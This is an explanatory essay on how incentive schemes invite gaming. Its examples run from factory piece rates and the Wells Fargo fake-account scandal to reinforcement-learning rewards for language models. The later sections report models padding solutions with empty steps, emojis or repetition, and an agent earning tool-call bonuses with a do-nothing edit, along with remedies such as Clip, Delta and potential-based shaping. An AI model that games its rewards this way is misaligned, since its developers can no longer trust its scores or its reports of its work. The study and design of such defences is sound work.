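Three of the factories paid a fixed hourly wage and two paid a piece rate, sometimes with a small fixed sum on top. Hong and colleagues explain the different responses with a version of the multitask model. A worker puts effort e₁ into quantity and e₂ into quality, at a cost of C(e₁, e₂). Base pay is γ + α₀e₁, where γ is a fixed sum and α₀ is the existing piece rate, which is zero for someone on a flat wage. The worker puts more effort into quantity until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

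- before the bonus: C₁ = α₀
- with the bonus: C₁ = α₀ + α₁

Here C₁ is the cost of a little more effort on quantity and α₁ is the bonus per unit above the target. Quality earns nothing, so in both cases the worker takes care only until more care would become a burden (C₂ = 0).

The explanation also works only if the cost of extra effort, C₁, rises at an increasing rate. Ignoring quality for now, suppose C₁ equals x², where x is effort on quantity beyond what the worker would do anyway. A bonus of 9 moves a worker on a flat wage from 0 to 3. A worker with an existing piece rate of 16 is already at 4, and the same bonus moves her only to 5, because 5² = 16 + 9. Since effort on quantity makes care more tiring, the worker who speeds up less also gives up less quality.

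The same model implies that the piece-rate workers had been taking less care all along, because a higher α₀ lowers quality even before any bonus. The bonus may have done little further damage because the ordinary piece rate had already lowered quality. The experiment cannot settle this, because the two groups did different jobs and their defect rates are not comparable.

Another, simpler explanation is that an experiment of this size could easily miss the expected rise in defects. Among workers on a flat wage, each 1 per cent of extra output came with about 2.2 per cent more defects. At the same ratio, the piece-rate workers' 3.7 per cent of extra output would have raised defects by only about 8 per cent.

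The researchers also did not assign base pay at random. Factories tended to use flat wages for work on production lines and piece rates for products that individuals made on their own. Hong and colleagues chose minor supporting jobs that needed little training, so workers probably had not picked these jobs for the way they paid. Still, a comparison of three factories with two is weak evidence that base pay alone made the difference.

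### Checks with and without a fine

Hong and colleagues kept visible monitoring low throughout, but Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) varied it in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*. They ran an internship with a computing company in Shenzhen, in which 59 students typed survey answers into a computer. Another firm had already entered the same surveys and checked them twice, so a program could find almost every error, whether or not a supervisor had looked at the work.

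For seven working days, each student earned a flat 50 yuan a day. For the next ten, students earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a supervisor checked their work that day. Supervisors checked half of the morning shift each day but only a tenth of the afternoon shift. The students had drawn their shifts at random and did not know that the checking rates differed.

A student who completed 50 questionnaires with errors in 4 per cent of the entries earned 60 yuan if nobody checked and 56.40 yuan if somebody did. Those errors therefore cost an average of 1.80 yuan a day on the morning shift and 0.36 yuan on the afternoon shift. Neither is a large sum, but the two groups responded differently:

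| | Flat daily wage | Piece rate with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, loose checks | 3.54% | 3.69% |
| Error rate, close checks | 3.54% | 3.37% |
| Words a day, loose checks | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| Words a day, close checks | 11,300 | 12,200 |

The piece rate raised output under both loose and close checks, but by less under close checks. Errors rose slightly under loose checks and fell under close ones. Each change in errors is at most weakly significant, but the 0.32 percentage point difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. That is about three errors per thousand words, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

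During the flat-wage period, supervisors reprimanded students for poor work but did not fine them. The closely checked group made as many errors as the loosely checked group and typed about a fifth less. Heywood and colleagues suggest that checks without reward or penalty discouraged people. But all the closely checked students worked in the morning and all the loosely checked ones in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain some of the gap in output.

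Another weakness is that every student moved from the flat wage to the piece rate on the same day, so some of the extra output may have come from practice. This matters less for the comparison between close and loose checks, because both groups had the same amount of practice. The students also needed an internship certificate to graduate, which may have made them more careful than ordinary employees.

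Students who found the job meaningful, or who thought another internship would be hard to find, typed more and made fewer errors. Heywood and colleagues estimate that choosing committed workers reduces errors most when checks are loose, so a firm may be able to spend less on inspectors if it hires more carefully.

In other experiments, quality also depended on checks. Guiteras and Jack found that monitoring quality made piece-rate workers in Malawi more careful, though they produced somewhat less. Shi studied workers who thinned trees and had to redo any that failed a sample inspection, a rule much like Safelite's. Piece rates raised their output without lowering its quality.

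### When careless work pays better

A fine deters carelessness only if it outweighs the effort that carelessness saves, which depends on how hard the job is. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, Paarsch and Shearer (2000) estimated how tree planters at a firm in British Columbia responded to piece rates. A seedling planted with folded roots or in a shallow hole is likely to die, and the government or a timber company can fine the firm for bad planting.

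A working paper, Paarsch and Shearer (1996), describes the data and the model in detail. It covers 17 people who planted trees under both pay schemes in 1991, with 983 daily records. They averaged 977 trees a day on piece rates and 614 on fixed wages. But the firm tended to pay fixed wages where the ground was steep or hard, and anyone would have planted fewer trees there.

In the model, the firm can enforce a minimum amount of good planting. Beyond that, a planter on piece rates chooses between planting extra trees well and planting them badly, which at the extreme means throwing the seedlings away and claiming the money. Good planting takes more effort on hard ground, while throwing a seedling away is equally easy anywhere. Let s measure how easy the ground is, k the cost of effort, p the chance that an inspector detects bad planting, and f the scale of the planter's fine. The planter does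 the extra work well only if

s > √(k / 2pf)

Raising the piece rate makes good and bad planting more rewarding in the same proportion, so workers plant more trees but don't change their choice between care and carelessness. Higher fines or more frequent checks do change that choice. If fines and checks stay the same, the firm does better to pay a fixed wage where the ground is hard enough to make cheating likely. Paarsch and Shearer give this as the reason the firm uses two pay schemes.

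They then used the model to separate the effect of pay from the effect of the ground. The upper limit on the effect of pay is the whole gap between the two schemes, 366 trees a day after allowing for differences between planters. The lower limit is the gap in pay, equivalent to about 60 trees, because the firm would not pay people extra unless it gained at least as much in output. The working paper's best estimate is 88.5 trees, which is 9.1 per cent of output on piece rates, or a gain of about 10 per cent over what the same people would have planted on a fixed wage. The published article puts the gain at 22.6 per cent, with limits of 8.8 and 60.4 per cent. The best estimate more than doubled between versions, so it clearly depends a good deal on the details of the model.

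Paarsch and Shearer conclude that only part of the 22.6 per cent was valuable output, because planters responded to the piece rate partly by lowering quality. They inferred the loss of quality, since the payroll records contained no measure of it. The inference rests on the pattern of output and pay, and on the assumption that planters do all of their extra work well or all of it badly.

Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, ran an experiment at a tree-planting firm and found that people worked 20 per cent faster under piece rates. Hong and colleagues list this experiment among those that found no effect on the quality of work. The evidence from tree planting is therefore fairly consistent on how much faster people work for a piece rate, but mixed on whether the quality of their work falls.

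### What workers believe about checks

Workers respond to the checks they expect, and the choice of pay scheme can affect what they expect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues tested this with 66 temporary workers who spent two days packing letters for a charity. Some earned a flat $9 an hour, and others $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. Each worker had to match letters with addresses, add the right enclosures, and look up every address in a long list so that no household received two letters.

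People on the piece rate were no faster, packing about 13 envelopes an hour compared with 14 on the flat wage. But they did the tedious record-keeping better, with 0.20 errors per envelope instead of 0.49. Serious errors, such as sending one household's letter to another, fell from 0.034 to 0.003 per envelope. The drop in serious errors is a fragile result, because errors varied so much between workers that one very careless person on the flat wage could account for most of it.

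Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that the piece rate worked partly as a signal that the employer could check quality. An employer who counts each person's envelopes can probably also check them, so a newcomer who knows nothing else about the employer has reason to be careful.

A laboratory experiment tested this explanation more directly. Students played managers and workers, and workers chose a quality of 1 or 2. About a quarter of the managers always detected low quality, and the worker was then fined automatically. The other managers could not detect it and had to pay more to run a piece rate. Workers could see the pay scheme but not which kind of manager they had. When a computer chose the scheme at random, workers could learn nothing about the manager from it, and average quality was 1.2 under piece rates and 1.4 under flat pay. When managers chose the scheme, average quality was 1.8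 under piece rates and 1.3 under flat pay.

The workers were right to read the piece rate as a warning that managers could detect low quality, because managers who could not do so chose it only about 1 per cent of the time. An employer who adopted piece rates without being able to check the work might get the same benefit at first, but it would probably fade as workers learned that careless work had no consequences.

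The envelope packers on piece rates earned about $10.60 an hour, so they may instead have worked better out of gratitude for the extra pay. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues surprised another group with a flat wage of $18 an hour. The higher wage had little effect on speed and no clear effect on errors, so gratitude for an extra $1.60 an hour is unlikely to explain the better work.

The field experiment has two other limits. Output did not rise, and 20 cents an envelope may have been too little to make workers hurry, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people do. The workers also had other reasons to be careful. The employer would invite them back for the second day only if their work was satisfactory, and the agency that had sent them could offer them more jobs.

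These results are compatible with those from Fujian. The factory workers had long worked under an inspection system that could not trace faults to individuals, so a new bonus gave them no reason to expect closer checks. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a quantity bonus did not lower quality on jobs where managers could observe it. They also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor of an economics journal that paid referees to submit reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their reports to authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

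The effect of a bonus also depends on how much quantity was already rewarded. Developers often add a per-action bonus where extra actions earned nothing before, which resembles the situation of the factory workers on a flat wage, who responded most strongly. Workers' beliefs about inspection are harder to apply to agent training. The training update depends on the rewards that rollouts receive, so a check that never changes a reward has no direct effect on what the model learns, however often the developer runs it.

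## Sales quotas at Wells Fargo and in enterprise software

Under an output quota, pay jumps when a worker reaches the target, whereas the Fujian factory workers' bonus grew gradually after they passed theirs. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors, gives an example from early 2012. A branch banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day over the quarter could receive $250, rising to $500 at about 11 sales a day and $800 at 13.

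Suppose the quarter has 60 working days, so nine sales a day adds up to 540. The 540th sale earns $250, and later sales earn nothing more until the 660th, which earns another $250. A linear piece rate like Safelite's that cost the bank the same at 540 sales would pay about 46 cents per sale.

A banker with 530 sales, ten short of the quota, and a day left has a strong reason to make up the difference by whatever means. A banker with 400 has no reason to sell anything that day and some reason to save a willing customer for the next quarter. Wells Fargo's quotas led bankers mostly to pad their sales counts, while quotas in software sales led to deals closing at the wrong time and at the wrong price.

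### Products per household

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. Executives cited the growth in this figure to investors as proof that the strategy was working, and that growth affected some of their pay.

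To keep the figure rising, senior managers set sales goals for the regions, which passed them down to branches and bankers. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because the managers expected only half the regions to meet them. The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, found that the incentive plans did not fit branch traffic, staff turnover or customer demand. If a branch has too few interested customers to reach its goal, its staff can only miss the goal or inflate their sales count.

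Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed the quota. Managers ranked employees against one another and in some areas called branches several times a day to ask about sales. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation, and found that staff often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. The records were not a random sample, and people under investigation may prefer blaming a manager to admitting they wanted the money. But $250 a quarter is little compared with a salary, so the penalty for missing the quota probably mattered more than the bonus.

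### Accounts that customers had not asked for

People consented to some of the accounts that bankers used to pad their sales numbers. Bankers talked customers into second checking accounts they did not need, and opened accounts for friends and relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

Much of what employees did to meet the quotas was illegal. In its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, which settled the federal criminal case, Wells Fargo admitted that employees had forged signatures and used customers' personal details to open accounts without their knowledge.

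The bank did try to reward only accounts that customers wanted, but employees found ways to meet each condition:

- A new checking or savings account earned sales credit only if it contained money, with a minimum of $100 in one case that the directors' lawyers reviewed. Employees moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding.
- A bill-payment account counted only once it had made a payment, so bankers encouraged customers to make a token one.
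- Customer surveys could have exposed unwanted accounts. Some employees entered false telephone numbers, and one branch manager's scheme removed at least 192 customers' numbers.

Every condition relied on a sign of use that staff could produce even if the customer never used the product. Similarly, Fan and colleagues' desktop agent could earn its bonus with a find-and-replace call that changed nothing.

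The bank also set a minimum for account quality. In 2010 it could cut a district manager's incentive pay if customers had put money into fewer than 85 per cent of new accounts. This second quota gave managers little reason to exceed the minimum. A later threshold of 87.5 per cent allowed one new account in eight to be empty. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above that threshold, and warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

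Employees also shifted sales between periods. Each January the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets, and bankers often held back December accounts to count them in the new year. From 2008 onwards, a smaller share of new accounts contained money in January than in the average month.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) gives the results of the bank's own search for accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015:

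| | Possibly unauthorized | Number that incurred fees | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts | 1,534,280 | about 85,000 | about $2 million |
| Credit card applications | 565,443 | about 14,000 | $403,145 |

These totals may include accounts that customers had approved, because the search could identify only suspicious cases. They also leave out most of the period of misconduct, which lasted from 2002 to 2016, because the search covered only about four of those years. The fees were tiny for a bank of this size, and the directors concluded that low-quality accounts cost it money. Senior managers accepted these accounts because they feared that stricter rules would also reduce sales of accounts that customers used. Many witnesses said the Community Bank's head of strategic planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

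### A count that could rise without new business

The published figure included every open product, even unused ones. The bank usually closed an empty checking or savings account within 90 days, but an unused debit card or bill-payment account could stay in the count for up to four years.

In 2013 Wells Fargo's cross-selling figure rose by 0.11 products per household. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of this came from adding existing money-transfer accounts, which the bank had not counted before. The rest came from an increase in products that customers had not used for at least a year. The bank reported record cross-selling to investors, although none of the rise came from growth in products that customers were using.

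Estimates of how much empty accounts inflated the figure differ widely. The directors' consultants found that removing deposit accounts without money lowered it by at most 0.02 in any quarter. Also removing possible cases of simulated funding and unauthorized credit cards lowered it by at most 0.04. But when the bank's managers developed a count of active products in 2015, they found that up to 10 per cent of products had gone unused in the previous 12 months, or about 0.6 of a product per household.

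The smaller estimate misses some of the padding because the consultants left out debit cards and bill-payment accounts. The larger estimate includes them, but it overstates the padding because it also counts products that customers had wanted but stopped using. The bank considered publishing the count of active products but never did, partly because executives expected investors to ask about past sales practices.

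The goals also grew from sales figures already inflated by unwanted accounts. Suppose a branch sells 100 accounts in a year, of which customers want 80, and its next goal is 110. If demand stays the same, the branch needs 30 unwanted accounts instead of 20, so a 10 per cent increase in sales requires 50 per cent more unwanted accounts. At Big Foot, rising targets gave workers a reason to hold back output. Wells Fargo's bankers had less opportunity to do this, because managers immediately criticised low sales.

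### Penalties and a new pay plan

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, with $100 million going to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to Los Angeles (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2016). The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales since 2011, nearly all of them from branches. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve the criminal investigation and related civil cases. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, $500 million of this was for investors whom the bank had misled.

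The bank could have tied bonuses to product use much earlier. In 2012 one of the Community Bank's senior staff suggested ending incentive payments for accounts that never received money and debit cards that nobody used, but the head of the division was unwilling to fundamentally change the sales model. The bank dropped its product sales goals on 1 October 2016 and introduced a new pay plan in January 2017.

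Wells Fargo later tied bankers' pay partly to whether customers used their accounts. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's new sales goals reward group performance* lists customer growth, customer feedback and product usage among the new measures. Bank documents in Banking Exchange's *New carrots for Wells sales* show that the plan gave more weight to branch-wide results. Bankers also received more of their pay as fixed salary. The new plan was thus closer to gain-sharing than to a payment for each account in use.

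One of the new measures would have made simulated funding pointless. *Wells Fargo's new bonuses*, in the Philadelphia Inquirer, lists growth in a household's balances among the measures for branches. Moving $100 from a customer's old account to a new one makes the new account look active but doesn't change the household's total balance.

There is little evidence on how well the plan worked. In early 2017, the bank announced that its customer survey scores had risen for three months in a row (Wells Fargo, 2017). Loyalty360's *Wells Fargo CEO Calls 2017 Transformational, Eyes Elevated Customer Experience* reports that by the end of 2017, customers' ratings of their latest visits had returned to their level before the 2016 settlements. These are the bank's own figures, and some recovery after a scandal was likely under any pay plan.

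The best measure of padding, the share of new accounts that customers put money into, had improved before the new pay plan began. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, then rose past 95 per cent by 2016. During that rise the bank monitored sales more closely and lowered its goals, though it kept them out of reach. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, but neither involved the new pay plan. Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) reports that the Comptroller ended its order in February 2024. The order covered the bank's controls as well as its incentives, so its end is weak evidence about the effect of paying for use.

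### Software deals that closed in the right quarter

People who sell large software systems to businesses usually earn a percentage of each sale, and the percentage rises with their total sales for the quarter or year. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a summary of Larkin's research on these commissions, gives a typical scale, in which the rate rises from 2 per cent at $100,000 in sales to 5 per cent at $500,000, 8 per cent at $1 million and 25 per cent at $8 million.

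Suppose each rate applies to the whole quarter's sales, and a salesperson has two customers ready to spend $600,000 each. If the deals close in different quarters, the commission is 5 per cent of each, or $60,000 in total. If both close in the same quarter, it is 8 per cent of $1.2 million, or $96,000.

The second customer may want a reason to sign early, so the salesperson offers 10 per cent off. Sales total $1.14 million and the commission is $91,200. The salesperson earns $31,200 more than if the deals had closed in separate quarters, while the vendor pays that extra commission and gives up $60,000 in revenue. The discount reduces the salesperson's own pay by only 8 cents for each dollar of revenue the vendor loses.

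*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) measured how often this happened at one leading software company. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a commentary on the study by a former software executive, 412 salespeople closed nearly 8,000 deals over seven years, with an average value of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30 per cent. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much the salesperson would have earned if it had closed one quarter earlier or later. He used this to identify deals that closed when it suited the salesperson, and then estimated the extra discount on them.

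Salespeople were good at timing their deals, and they accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. Larkin estimates that this cost the company 6 to 8 per cent of revenue.

A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry offered another explanation. Managers, not salespeople, push for deals at the end of a quarter because they need to report good results, and they normally have to approve a discount of 30 per cent. Customers have also learned to wait for the end of the quarter. These pressures are real, but they affect everyone in the company at the same time. Larkin's comparison depends on each salesperson's position on the commission scale, which differs between salespeople in the same quarter.

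Managers may have quotas too. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) studied sales records from 244 firms and found that managers close to their own quota had a particular reason to keep poor performers and give them lower targets. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of such decisions. Requiring a manager's approval for a discount is therefore a weak safeguard if the sale helps the manager reach a target.

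The company may still have been right to keep the scheme despite the lost revenue, because rising commissions may make people work harder, and Larkin's estimate does not include the value of that extra work. According to Kwak, Larkin also raises the possibility that the scheme attracts overconfident salespeople, who work hard for high rates they are unlikely to reach. Kwak suspects that firms keep such plans mainly because experienced salespeople would see any replacement as a pay cut.

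Timing effects also appear across whole industries. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, on top of the usual seasonal changes. Prices also vary with the fiscal year. These patterns are consistent with salespeople and executives hurrying to meet annual targets, but they are less direct evidence than Larkin's records of individual deals.

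### Ranking staff by the AI tokens they use

In 2026 some technology companies began to track how many tokens their employees used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the count measures how much people use AI, not what they achieve with it. Munis (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend".

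Staff padded their counts. In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that by July Meta and Amazon had both dropped their tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks. An Amazon executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". These reports do not show how much of the use was padding.

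Unlike a fixed quota, the threshold for the top 250 rises when other people use more tokens, so one employee's padding makes it harder for everyone else to qualify. Tokens are also even easier to add than bank accounts, because an employee can use more of them without a customer or a customer's details.

The case for such rankings is much like the case for rewarding an agent's tool calls. DORA, a research programme on software development, argues that a leaderboard can persuade hesitant developers to try a new tool, and that a team cannot benefit from a tool it never uses. This argument supports rewarding someone's first few attempts, but not rewarding the heaviest users for using the tool still more, as a ranking of the top 250 does.

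## Rewarding every step or call: mathematics and chemistry models

Developers can have a second model score each step of an agent's work, so that a good step receives a higher reward than a bad one, rather than counting actions as a token ranking does. In mathematics training, this still led to padding because the developers added the scores together. In chemistry, an agent padded its work under a reward that gave no credit for unnecessary calls.

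### Adding up step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on mathematics problems. Each model wrote a solution in steps and earned 5 points if the final answer was right. A second model, called a process reward model, scored the solution as it grew and added at most 1 point for each step.

The training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which credits each step with all the rewards from that step to the end of the solution. An early step therefore gets more credit when more rewarded steps follow it.

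Solutions grew much longer during training, with a sharp rise in the number of steps. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first five steps were bare headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Together they earned 4.78 points, almost as much as a right answer. Later steps contained a single word or an emoji. "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" 0.13. The whole solution earned 146.42 points, and since no step can earn more than 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

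The scoring model rated these last steps as poor, but a poor score was still above zero, as if a factory paid 12 cents for every piece its inspector had rejected.

The headings probably score high because of how Gao and colleagues trained the scoring model. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A heading with no content passes this test easily because it doesn't stop the language model from reaching the right answer.

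Gao and colleagues rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for each step of its solutions as well as for right answers. Six high-scoring steps earned more than a right answer, and accuracy fell. Before training, the model solved 24.9 per cent of the test problems in MATH, a standard set of hard mathematics questions. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6 per cent. With step scores added, accuracy was 11.2 per cent after the first of five passes through the training questions, and it fell further in later passes. Normalizing the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the fall. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after two passes and 12.4 per cent after five.

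### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then tested two ways of limiting what a solution could earn from its steps. Let sₖ be the score of step k, and K the number of steps. The first method, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing and a step that scores below it loses points, so a solution can earn at most zero from its steps.

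The second method, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

- rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ = sₖ for the second-to-last step
- rₖ = 0 for the last step, which the reward for the answer already covers

When these payments are added up, the later scores cancel and only s₁ remains.

Take a solution of three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. One padded version adds three empty steps at the end, each scoring 0.2. Another writes the second step four times. The steps earn these totals:

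| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip, η = 0.5 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three steps | 2.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Three empty steps added | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second step written four times | 4.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, both kinds of padding increase the total reward. Clip penalizes the empty steps but not the repetition of a step that scores above the threshold. Under Delta, the rewards in the version with empty steps are 0.3, −0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the same 0.9 as before.

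Delta still leaves some incentive to write another step. PPO evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. An empty step therefore still receives credit for its own 0.2, unless it is the last one. But earlier steps no longer gain from it, so the credit cannot build up as the solution gets longer.

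Two simpler remedies worked less well when Gao and colleagues tried them on artificially padded solutions. One divided the total score by the number of steps, and the other subtracted a fixed amount for each step. Both could still rank a padded solution above the original if it repeated the last sentence enough times. The average rises whenever the model repeats a step that scores higher than the rest.

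The small model scored 30.6 per cent on MATH when rewarded for right answers alone, 30.3 per cent with Clip, 30.7 per cent with Delta and 31.4 per cent with both. Across six models, using both methods changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding right answers alone. The gains were larger, from 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers with some randomness instead of always choosing the most likely next word. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added fairly little.

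### Scoring a solution by its worst step

A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, which suggests scoring a solution by its lowest step score instead of the total, so that adding a step can never raise the score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Stop Summation*. The worst step and every step before it are credited with the lowest score, and the steps after it receive nothing. In the example above, the original solution and the version with repeats would both score 0.6, and the version with empty steps would score 0.2.

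Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on the sum of the scores, and it collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 it averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 per cent before training. It had learned to describe how one might solve a problem without doing the calculation, because plans tended to score well and a calculation could lose points for a mistake.

Scoring by the worst step kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The model did about as well as one that trained on right answers alone, and on one of the tests it reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent of the training steps. But three kinds of failure still appeared in these experiments:

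- **Replies with no solution.** Around step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This eventually happened in every run that relied only on the scoring model. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scoring model reads from the beginning and cannot tell that nothing follows a harmless opening. Using the lowest score probably contributes, since a reply with one step has only one chance to score badly.
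- **Solutions in a single step.** The software divided solutions into steps at blank lines. Under one way of calculating the advantage, solutions with more steps did worse, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced one enormous step.
- **Repetition.** In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

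The first failure was that using the minimum step score could reward a reply with almost no steps, the opposite of the padding that the sum encouraged. The remedy was to check the final answer on about a tenth of the training problems, which kept the main run stable. That model averaged 53.3 per cent on the five tests, against 48.3 per cent for one rewarded only for right answers. About nine tenths of this lead came from a single contest, so it is weak evidence that combining step scores with answer checks is better in general.

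### Paying for progress

The problem of repeated rewards is much older than language models. Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal, and the program learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. If each metre towards the goal earns a point and each metre away carries no penalty, a lap with 10 metres in each direction earns 10 points.

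The obvious remedy is to take the points back when the bicycle moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule, known as potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which measures how much progress each state represents. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

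where γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. A lap that returns to its starting point earns 10 points and loses 10.

When γ is below 1, an agent can gain a small amount of extra reward by going round a loop. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) puts this gain at no more than about 0.06 for a six-step loop in a navigation task. But the loop also delays all later reward. Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. Going straight to the goal earns a total of 1 in extra reward. If the agent goes round the loop first, it earns 0.059, but the remaining reward arrives six steps later and is worth only 0.941, so the total is still 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement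 Learning* (2026) gives the general result that single steps in a loop may earn extra reward, but no strategy can raise its total by looping.

Rewards of this kind leave the best strategy unchanged, even if the developer has chosen a poor measure of progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse strategy look best in some environment, unless the developer knows more about the task. For tasks that end, the potential must be zero at the end of every attempt, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Otherwise the agent keeps the final potential as a reward for stopping in a promising state.

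This condition excludes a bonus for each tool call. The bonus can be written as the change in a potential equal to the bonus amount times the number of calls so far. But the number of calls never goes down and isn't reset to zero at the end, so the bonuses don't cancel. Rewarding changes in a measure prevents padding only if useless actions leave the measure unchanged.

Delta uses the same kind of cancellation but subtracts in the opposite order, so its total depends on the first score instead of the last. The theorem identifies which behaviour earns the most, but a training run may still fail to find it.

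### Software and household agents

In 2026, researchers applied this idea to agents that take dozens of actions on one task. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, trained agents to fix bugs in software. Their measure of progress is

Φ = 0.05 × (share of relevant files found and read) + 0.2 × V

where V is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed, minus a penalty if tests that used to pass now fail. The penalty is 0.1 for any such damage plus half the share of those tests that fail. Each action earns the change in Φ, and earlier actions get a smaller share of later gains and losses, because a good edit often depends on an earlier search.

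Reading a file a second time earns nothing. If 100 tests passed at the start and the agent breaks one, V falls by 0.105, so the action loses 0.021. Fixing the test earns the 0.021 back, so the agent gains nothing by breaking working code and repairing it. Cui and colleagues reran the tests after every edit on a separate copy of the code while the agent kept working, which added only about two seconds to an average attempt.

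On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, the agents compared as follows:

| Training | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 |
| Reward for the result (GRPO) | 58.2% | 113.5 |
| Result, plus rewards for tool-call format and choice | 57.9% | 107.4 |
| Result, plus change in progress | 63.8% | 81.8 |

The method in the third row rewards well-formed calls and preferred tools when the final result is good enough. It did no better than rewarding the result alone. Attempts also became more than 40 per cent longer when training rewarded only the result, so a model can take more turns without a bonus for them. The model rewarded for progress solved more tasks in about as many turns as the untrained model took.

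For a harder task, writing a whole program from a specification, Cui and colleagues changed the measure to the number of passing tests. A single edit can change hundreds of results, so they counted at most 6 lost or 3 gained tests per action, with each test worth 0.1. With these limits, losses and gains no longer always cancel out. An agent that breaks 6 tests in one edit and repairs them in another loses 0.6 and regains only 0.3. But if it breaks 20 tests in one edit, it still loses only 0.6, and it can then repair them over seven edits to earn 2.0, for a net gain of 1.4.

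Nothing in the results suggests that the agents exploited this. On one test of writing whole programs, they averaged 90 turns and scored higher than agents trained on the result alone, which averaged 124. Large losses followed by gradual repairs may simply have been too rare for training to reinforce them. The clipped reward still lacks the guarantee that the theorem provides for the unclipped one.

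Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with agents that do simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks when the agent achieved, spoiled or repaired each subgoal. Spoiling a subgoal also reduces the value of later subgoals that depend on it. The reward for each step is the change in total progress, limited in most runs to between -0.3 and 0.3.

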